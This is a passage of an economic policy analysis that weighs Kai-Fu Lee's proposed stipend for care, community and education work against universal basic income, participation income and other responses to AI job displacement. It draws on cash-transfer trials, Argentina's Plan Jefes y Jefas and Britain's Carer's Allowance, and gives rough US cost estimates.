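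Recipients responded very differently. OpenResearch describes Bethany, who left her job to homeschool three children, and Nathan, who cut his 50-hour work week in half to be with his four-year-old son. Tara lived on the money during a year of job training that led to a full-time position. Shawn, who had been working 72 hours a week, took a break and mostly played a video game. Parents reported supervising their children more closely, especially in the poorest and single-parent households, according to Business Wire. They may have changed how they spent time with their children without spending more time with them.

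The results support Lee's doubts about founders. Recipients became more interested in starting a business and more willing to take risks, but they were not significantly more likely to start one. The businesses they did start were small, such as printing T-shirts or putting a vending machine in an apartment block. Recipients' well-being improved in the first year but returned to the control group's level in the second.

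The argument about bad work also has some support. One recipient said, "I don't have to take a crappy job just because I need income". Recipients were more likely to be looking for work but applied for fewer jobs, and their spells without a job lasted 0.8 months longer on average. Yet those in work had no better jobs than the control group on a combined measure of 35 items, and Vivalt and colleagues could rule out an average wage gain of more than 60 cents an hour. The money let people be choosier but did not lead them to better work, at least within three years. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* on attitudes toward work reports that recipients came to see work as more important, including as a requirement for government health insurance.

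Lee was therefore probably right that cash alone will not move many people into care or education. The study did not test whether a condition would, because nobody in it received $1,000 a month in return for an activity. About 57 percent of the participants had children living with them. A stipend that counted parenting could have paid most of those parents for care they already provided, without increasing it.

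Employment results from other American trials are more favorable. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reviews 122 pilots and finds an average increase in employment of 0.8 percentage points across the 30 randomized trials with published employment results. Only four of the 30 had 500 or more people receiving the payments, and small trials give erratic results. Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) concludes from more than 40 pilots that cash strengthens employment. The organization campaigns for guaranteed income, and its evidence includes participants' own accounts and studies without random assignment. The OpenResearch study is a better guide because it had a large sample, used payroll records, and achieved response rates above 95 percent in its main surveys.

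None of these trials can show what a permanent payment to everyone would do. The OpenResearch participants knew that their payments would stop after three years, and they searched harder for work as the end approached. With an income for life, more of them might have left their jobs or started four-year degrees. A universal payment would also have wider effects that payments to 1,000 people spread over 19 counties could not have. If every worker could refuse an unpleasant job, employers might have to pay more for it. The taxes needed to fund the payment would reduce what people kept from working, whereas nonprofit organizations distributed the money in the study. People might also feel differently about not working if many of their neighbors had stopped. Alaska has long paid a dividend to nearly all its residents, but the 2019 payment of $1,606 was too small to test any of this. The participants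 were also living through a recovery in which jobs were becoming easier to find, the opposite of what Lee expects.

### Other ways to reward a contribution

Several people have proposed something between UBI and an ordinary job. The best known proposal is British economist Anthony Atkinson's participation income. The economist Daniel Susskind proposed a conditional basic income in *A World Without Work* (2020). Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's deep-learning research team and the online education company Coursera, has suggested paying unemployed people to study. Ai-jen Poo, who organizes domestic workers in the United States, wants better care jobs.

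| Proposal | Who is paid | For what |
|---|---|---|
| Lee's stipend | Displaced workers, or possibly anyone who takes part | Care work, community service or education |
| Participation income | Any adult who takes part in society, including people in ordinary jobs | Paid work, care, volunteering or study; people unable to work also qualify |
| Susskind's conditional basic income | Members of a community, as the community defines them | Paid work or another contribution that the community values |
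| Ng's payment for study | Unemployed people | Learning skills that help them return to work |
| Poo's care jobs | Employed care workers | Looking after children, older people and disabled people |

Anthony Atkinson (1996), in *The Case for a Participation Income*, wanted the payment to reduce people's dependence on means-tested benefits. It would supplement an improved system of social insurance and could work alongside a minimum wage. He added the participation condition largely because he believed voters who worried about dependency would not support an unconditional payment. The basic income scholar Louise Haagh, quoted by BIEN, thought he also valued participation for its own sake.

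The important difference between participation income and Lee's plan is that participation income counts paid work. Earthbound Report's *What is a participation income* (2016) describes a payment for anyone who contributes to society, whether in a formal job or by caring for someone. A poorly paid home care worker would receive it on top of her wages. Under Lee's plan, she would apparently receive nothing extra, while her neighbor would receive a salary for looking after his own mother. Participation income is therefore fairer to people who already do such work for a living, but it gives them less reason to change what they do. The later *Enabling participation income for an ecosocial state* (2021) puts more emphasis on care and ecological work, which brings its version closer to Lee's list.

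Susskind shared Lee's concern with reciprocity. He expected people with jobs to resent supporting people without them unless everyone visibly contributed, so he proposed that those who could not contribute through paid work do so in some other way. Lee named three kinds of qualifying activity, whereas Susskind left communities to decide what counts, which could include art or political work. Susskind also required recipients to be members of the community, so a recent immigrant might not qualify.

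Ng's idea covers only the education part of Lee's stipend. *AI Guru Andrew Ng on the Job Market of Tomorrow*, an interview, calls it a conditional basic income. Unlike Lee's plan, it is meant to return people to employment through study, so it assumes that there will be jobs for them. Lee's warning about people training for the wrong occupation applies to this proposal more than to the others.

Poo's approach differs most from Lee's because she wants to improve jobs rather than pay people outside them. In The Fuller Project's *Ai-jen Poo's big idea*, she compares care today with American manufacturing in the 1930s, when factory work was dangerous and badly paid. Unions and federal policy turned factory work into a route to the middle class, and she thinks they could make care "the manufacturing of the AI era". The government would invest in public child care and in home care through Medicaid,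 the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Care workers would have wages and unions, so their work would clearly be a job rather than compulsory volunteering.

A daughter caring for her father would not get a salary from such jobs, though Poo also campaigns for paid family leave. There are also unlikely to be enough of these jobs for everyone. Poo says that about 9 million Americans work in care and early education and that home care will need at least 1.7 million more over the next decade, whereas McKinsey estimated that 11 million workers may have to change occupation by 2035. But Poo's plan addresses a problem that Lee identified and that his stipend might make worse. He expected displaced workers to compete for care jobs and hold down wages, and a large supply of people already on a government stipend could do the same.

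### What AI company leaders proposed in 2026

In a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for better data on job displacement and incentives to slow it, with measures such as UBI if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor (Fortune, 2026). In that case, he wrote, "long-term income support for a significant fraction of the labor force" would probably be necessary (quoted in Knight, 2026, *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*). He suggested paying for it by taxing the relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax.

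Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* ties its proposals to unemployment. At around 5 percent, it recommends measures such as training grants and wage insurance. At 10 percent, it prioritizes more generous unemployment insurance. It considers basic income only for unprecedented unemployment, along with public wealth funds and ways of sharing company equity. Anthropic agrees with Lee that money is not enough and writes that there is "dignity in work", but unlike him, it concludes that society should try to keep people in jobs. Its summary attaches no participation requirement to the basic income.

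Altman has moved from proposing cash alone toward giving people ownership. Knight reports that in May 2026 he told The Atlantic that fixed payments alone would not be enough, and that he favored a public wealth fund or "universal basic compute", a share of AI computing power for everyone. According to Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, Altman has also suggested a 2.5 percent annual tax on large companies' market value, payable in shares. Liu notes that an earlier version of Altman's fund, which also taxed land, would have paid each person only about $13,500 a year after ten years. Ownership would let people's income grow with AI companies' profits. But a dividend requires no more of them than UBI does, so this change has not brought Altman closer to Lee.

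Critics of these proposals share Lee's suspicion of the industry's motives. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, notes that OpenAI published its policy paper while facing growing competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Supporters of UBI have similar worries. Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, an article for BIEN, warns that a guaranteed payment could buy public acceptance of AI while a few companies keep the gains.

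OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, released in April 2026, proposes support for care work. *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, OpenAI's summary of the paper, calls for more jobs in care, education and community services, which are almost exactly Lee's three categories. However, education here means jobs such as teaching, whereas Lee would pay the students. The same item proposes "direct support" that recognizes caregiving as economically valuable, which is closer to Lee's stipend than anything in Amodei's or Altman's proposals. The paper describes all of its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory", and the summary gives no amount or eligibility rules for the caregiving support.

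## Who would qualify, who would check and who would pay

Lee gave no amount or eligibility rules for the stipend. In the Journal essay, he also set no minimum number of hours and no way to check that people did the work. How the stipend would work in practice therefore mostly has to be inferred from similar programs.

### Displaced workers or everyone who cares

Lee left open whether the stipend would go only to displaced workers or to anyone who does the work. If anyone can qualify, much of the money would go to people who already provide care and have lost nothing to AI. They may well deserve it, but the money would buy little additional care. If only displaced workers can qualify, two neighbors could each spend their days looking after a mother with dementia, and only the one who lost a bank job to AI would be paid. The other might have given up her own job years earlier to provide the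 same care. That is hard to reconcile with Lee's wish to bring dignity to care work.

Restricting the stipend to displaced workers would also require officials to decide who lost a job because of AI. That would be hard to determine if, for example, a bank laid off a teller after adopting new software and losing customers to a competitor. The restriction would also exclude people who were never hired. The 2026 employment data are consistent with firms hiring fewer beginners, so a 23-year-old who can't get a job at any accounting firm may have been harmed by AI as much as anyone, but would not count as displaced.

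Lee's 2017 proposal avoided this problem, because he offered the payment to people in financial need whatever the cause. But if officials counted household income, a carer whose husband earned a good wage would get nothing. To avoid this in a participation income, Laruffa, McGann and Murphy (2021) suggest in *Enabling Participation Income for an Eco-Social State* counting only each person's own income, setting the limit well above the poverty line, and withdrawing the payment gradually above that limit.

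It is also unclear whether someone with a full-time job could claim the stipend for looking after her father in the evenings. Allowing this would increase the number of recipients further, while preventing it would require the government to set a limit on earnings, which has worked badly in Britain.

### Why checking is difficult

De Wispelaere and Stirton (2007) argued in *The Public Administration Case against Participation Income* that a payment with a broad participation requirement is very hard to run. They were writing about Anthony Atkinson's proposal, 11 years before Lee's book. Applying their argument to Lee's stipend is an inference, but a reasonable one, because both proposals count care, volunteering and study as qualifying activities.

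The first difficulty is writing the eligibility rule. A government could require ten hours a week of specified activities, such as studying at a university or caring for a dependent parent. Everyone would understand this rule, but it would exclude a man who looks after an elderly neighbor, and people might set up charities just to collect the payment. The government could instead pay for any "socially valued activity", but then each caseworker would have to decide what society values. Or it could publish a detailed table of approved courses, organizations and kinds of care, but the table would be so long that few claimants would understand it, and overworked caseworkers would fall back on rules of thumb.

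Officials would have to check whether people were doing what they claimed. Employers keep payroll records and colleges keep enrollment records, but nobody keeps a reliable record of care at home. To learn how many hours a woman spent caring for her father last week, an official would have to intrude on the family or take her word for it, and taking people's word would let those who do no caring claim the stipend too.

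Penalties also cause problems. De Wispelaere and Stirton noted that most penalties in the main American cash program for poor families were for missing an appointment or filling out a form badly, and that some families lost their whole payment as a result. Someone who spends all day caring for a person with dementia is quite likely to miss an appointment.

De Wispelaere and Stirton concluded that a government cannot have a wide choice of activities, a genuine requirement and a cheap, unobtrusive system all at once. It has to give up one of them:

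- If it checks everything strictly, it needs a large bureaucracy and has to pry into people's homes.
- If it pays only for activities that are easy to verify, it leaves out most care and volunteering. The payment then resembles existing welfare programs that require claimants to work or train.
- If it takes people's word, the requirement becomes a symbol and the payment is nearly a UBI.

*The Case Against Participation Income: Political, Not Merely Administrative* (2018) predicts that participation income would lose its political support over whether to check that recipients meet its condition (BIEN, *Political Quarterly special issue on Tony Atkinson's Participation Income*, 2018). People who want recipients to give something back would insist on checks, while those who accepted the condition only as a step toward UBI would prefer to ignore it.

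Checking who qualifies would probably be even harder for the stipend than for participation income. Participation income would also go to people in ordinary jobs, whom payroll records identify. The Citizen's Income Trust cites Malcolm Torry's calculation that Atkinson's conditions would exclude only 1.2 percent of the British population. The checks therefore look like a poor use of money, but mistakes would also cost little. Lee's stipend would exclude many more people, and a much larger share of its recipients would be doing things that nobody records. A full salary would also tempt people to cheat more than a modest supplement would.

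### Trusting people to take part

Laruffa and colleagues replied that governments do not need strict checks when people want to do the activity. In their version, officials and claimants agree on the activities, and officials encourage participation by offering worthwhile choices instead of threatening penalties.

Several Dutch municipalities tried something similar with social assistance, a means-tested benefit, after strict monitoring had produced poor results. In these "trust experiments", advisers built plans around what claimants thought important, including education and volunteering, and did not monitor claimants closely. According to an evaluation that Laruffa and colleagues cite, participants had better employment results than a reference group, and their well-being, perceived health and confidence in their own abilities improved more.

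This is a good answer to the worry that a participation requirement must be demeaning, but it is less helpful on cost. The Dutch claimants still had to show that they were poor, so relaxing the checks on participation did not open the benefit to everyone. Lee left out the test of need in 2018. If officials also took people's word about their activities, little would stop anyone from claiming the stipend, and it would become a very generous UBI. Laruffa and colleagues kept an income test in their own proposal and acknowledged that their approach works best where local government is strong and has close ties with community groups.

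*A defence of participation income* (Pérez-Muñoz, 2015) proposes organizing the payment as a civic service program for needs that businesses do not meet. This would make the community service in Lee's plan much easier to check, because a school or charity can record which volunteers turned up, but it would not help anyone check whether a daughter is looking after her father at home.

### Argentina's Plan Jefes y Jefas

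Argentina tried to enforce a participation requirement on a large scale during its economic crisis. In January 2002 the government introduced Plan Jefes y Jefas for unemployed heads of household with children under 18 or disabled dependents. It paid 150 pesos a month, about half the average household income per person, and reached about 2 million households by the end of the year.

Officials soon had reason to think the money was going to the wrong people. More than half of the country's workers had informal jobs, so officials could confirm only that an applicant had no formal one. They also could not check who was the head of a household, and some couples reportedly split up on paper and "shared" their children to claim twice. The government therefore began requiring at least 20 hours a week of community work, training or school. Participants could also take a subsidized job with a private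 company.

Using household surveys from October 2002, Galasso and Ravallion found in *Social Protection in a Crisis* that 64 percent of participants were doing the required hours. The World Bank, which helped pay for the program, had wanted 90 percent. Compliance was 83 percent among people who described the program as their main activity and 16 percent among the rest.

Galasso and Ravallion also found that about a third of recipients were ineligible, counting only children of the household head or the head's spouse as dependents. If any child in the home had counted, about 7 percent would have been ineligible. The choice of definition could decide whether a young mother living with her own parents qualified. Lee's stipend would need similar decisions about which relatives and friends count.

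Argentina's Jefes program did not count looking after one's own family as an approved activity, so it was enforcing only the parts of Lee's list that are easier to check. Even so, more than a third of participants did not complete the required hours. The government had expanded the program very quickly during a crisis, and a rich country with time to prepare could probably do better. An earlier and much smaller Argentine program, Trabajar, tightly enforced 30 to 40 hours of work a week, and 80 percent of its workers came from the poorest fifth of the population. Jefes was less well targeted than Trabajar, but better targeted than most social spending in Argentina.

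The program also attracted people who had not lost jobs in the crisis. A year earlier, 38 percent of the participants had been neither working nor looking for work. Galasso and Ravallion estimated that the program drew in as many people who would otherwise have stayed out of the workforce as people who would otherwise have been unemployed. A stipend meant for displaced workers could also attract homemakers and early retirees. Lee might welcome them, but including them would make the stipend more expensive.

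### Britain's Carer's Allowance

Carer's Allowance is closer to the care part of Lee's plan. It goes to people who spend at least 35 hours a week looking after someone with a disability. In 2023/24 the government paid £3.7 billion to 903,000 people in England and Wales. The person receiving care must already get a disability benefit, so officials have some evidence that the care is needed even if they cannot count the hours. This check would not work for parents of healthy toddlers, who would qualify for Lee's stipend. Full-time students cannot claim the allowance.

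The allowance is low, at £83.30 a week in 2025/26, or £2.38 an hour for someone who provides the minimum 35 hours. Recipients could earn no more than £196 a week after tax and certain expenses. If they earned more, they lost the whole payment for that week.

This limit has caused most of the known problems. Sayce (2025), in *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments*, found that officials had detected earnings-related overpayments for one in five working carers between 2019 and 2024. The true number could be much higher, because officials examined only about half of the alerts from the tax authority. In 2023/24 they identified 339 new overpayments of more than £10,000 each. Sayce blamed unclear rules and guidance rather than widespread carelessness by carers. Carers whose hours varied often could not tell how officials would average their earnings, so they did not know what to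 report.

None of this is evidence that people were pretending to care for someone. Earnings above the limit accounted for 57.6 percent of the overpayment cases that officials sent for debt recovery in 2023/24, although only about 15 percent of recipients had paid work. The other 42.4 percent may have included people who had stopped caring and people who had broken a different rule, such as the one on full-time study. The department estimated an overall overpayment rate of 3.9 percent for 2024/25. This low rate does not establish that nearly everyone provides 35 hours of care, because the hours are so hard to observe.

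The government has accepted 38 of Sayce's 40 recommendations in full or in part and will reassess past overpayments, the minister responsible told Parliament (Hansard, *Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments*, 2025). A stipend with the same kind of earnings limit would do more damage because the payment would be larger. At $30,000 a year, a carer who earned one dollar too much would owe about $577 for that week. Reducing the stipend gradually as earnings rose would prevent this, but officials would still have to track changing earnings.

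### An illustration for the United States

A rough calculation shows how much the cost depends on who qualifies. The $30,000 stipend is an assumption, so the result is only an illustration. The calculation uses approximate figures of 270 million adults, a labor force of 170 million, and 63 million people who already look after a relative or friend who is ill, disabled or frail. It is also based on AI displacing 20 percent of the labor force, the lower end of Lee's forecast.

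| Policy | People paid | Payment per year | Gross cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBI for all adults | 270 million | $10,000 | $2.7 trillion |
| Stipend for displaced workers | 34 million | $30,000 | $1.02 trillion |
| Stipend for displaced workers and existing family carers | 97 million | $30,000 | $2.91 trillion |

If only displaced workers qualify, the stipend costs less than half as much as the UBI, even though each recipient gets three times as much. Adding existing carers makes it more expensive than the UBI. The two cost the same when 90 million people, a third of all adults, receive the stipend.

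The largest figure counts displaced workers twice if they are already family carers. If every displaced worker were also a carer, the total would fall to $1.89 trillion. But the figure also leaves out parents of healthy young children, whom Lee wanted to pay too. An hours requirement would save a lot of money, since many carers help for only part of the week. If a quarter of the 63 million carers qualified, the total would be about $1.49 trillion, but the government would have to check their hours.

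The cost depends just as much on the job forecast. If only the 11 million workers who McKinsey thinks may have to change occupation claimed the stipend, and all did so at once, it would cost $330 billion a year.

These are all gross costs, the total amounts the government pays out. The net cost is the gross cost minus what the government gets back through higher taxes and savings on other benefits. The two differ greatly for a UBI because many recipients still have good incomes. An engineer who receives $10,000 and pays $10,000 more in tax adds to the gross cost but not to the net cost. If half of all adults were in her position and the rest paid nothing extra, the net cost of the UBI would be $1.35 trillion.

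Taxes would recover less of the stipend than of a UBI, because most displaced workers would have little other income to tax. The government could tax the stipend itself, like any other salary, and would spend less on unemployment benefits. Even so, a comparison of gross costs exaggerates how much more a UBI would cost than a stipend for displaced workers. It also leaves out the cost of checking, which a UBI would mostly avoid.

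### Taxing the gains from AI

Lee has consistently wanted to fund support for displaced workers by taxing those who profit from AI. In 2017 he expected the money to come mainly from wealthy companies and warned that tax rates would have to be high. A year later he told WBUR that some companies might make net profits of hundreds of billions of dollars, and that taxing the additional income would be "reasonable and fairly easy".

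Suppose such companies each made $300 billion a year and paid an extra 30 percent on everything above $100 billion. Each would owe $60 billion, so the government would need 17 of them to pay for 34 million displaced workers, and 49 to pay for existing carers as well. In the Journal essay, Lee cited a forecast by the consulting firm PwC that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world's wealth by 2030, but only part of that would be profit that the United States could tax.

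If Robert Atkinson is right that competition will pass most of the gains on to consumers, the government will have to raise more of the money for the stipend from consumers. Timing could also be a problem, because displaced workers would need the stipend as soon as they lost their jobs, when AI companies might still be spending heavily and making little profit.

In 2017 Lee also pointed out that people who lose their jobs stop paying income tax on their wages. If each of the 34 million displaced workers had paid $5,000 a year, the government would lose $170 billion in revenue while its spending rose by $1.02 trillion. It would lose this revenue whether it chose a stipend, a UBI or neither, so the loss doesn't favor either policy. But a new tax on AI would have to raise more than the cost of the stipend to keep the budget balanced.

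Lee has always been less hopeful about poor countries. In 2017 he thought high taxes might work in the United States and China, which would have enough successful AI companies, but he saw "insurmountable problems" elsewhere. Most of the profits would go to those two countries, while population growth in the developing world would add to the number of people without work. Ganglani reports that in December 2026 Lee thought such a tax could work "for most countries", but that poor countries, which probably lack AI tycoons to tax, would still be "in a tough position".

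In 2017 Lee thought these countries could avoid poverty only by becoming economic dependents of the United States or China. They would accept welfare subsidies and in return let the richer country's AI companies keep profiting from their users. People in a poor country would then rely for their income on a foreign government, which could reduce the subsidy whenever its own voters objected. A poor country could instead try to tax AI services sold to its residents, but companies might pass some of the tax on to customers who have little money. Even if it found the funds, it would have trouble running a stipend, because where most work is informal, as in Argentina in 2002, officials cannot easily tell who has lost a job.
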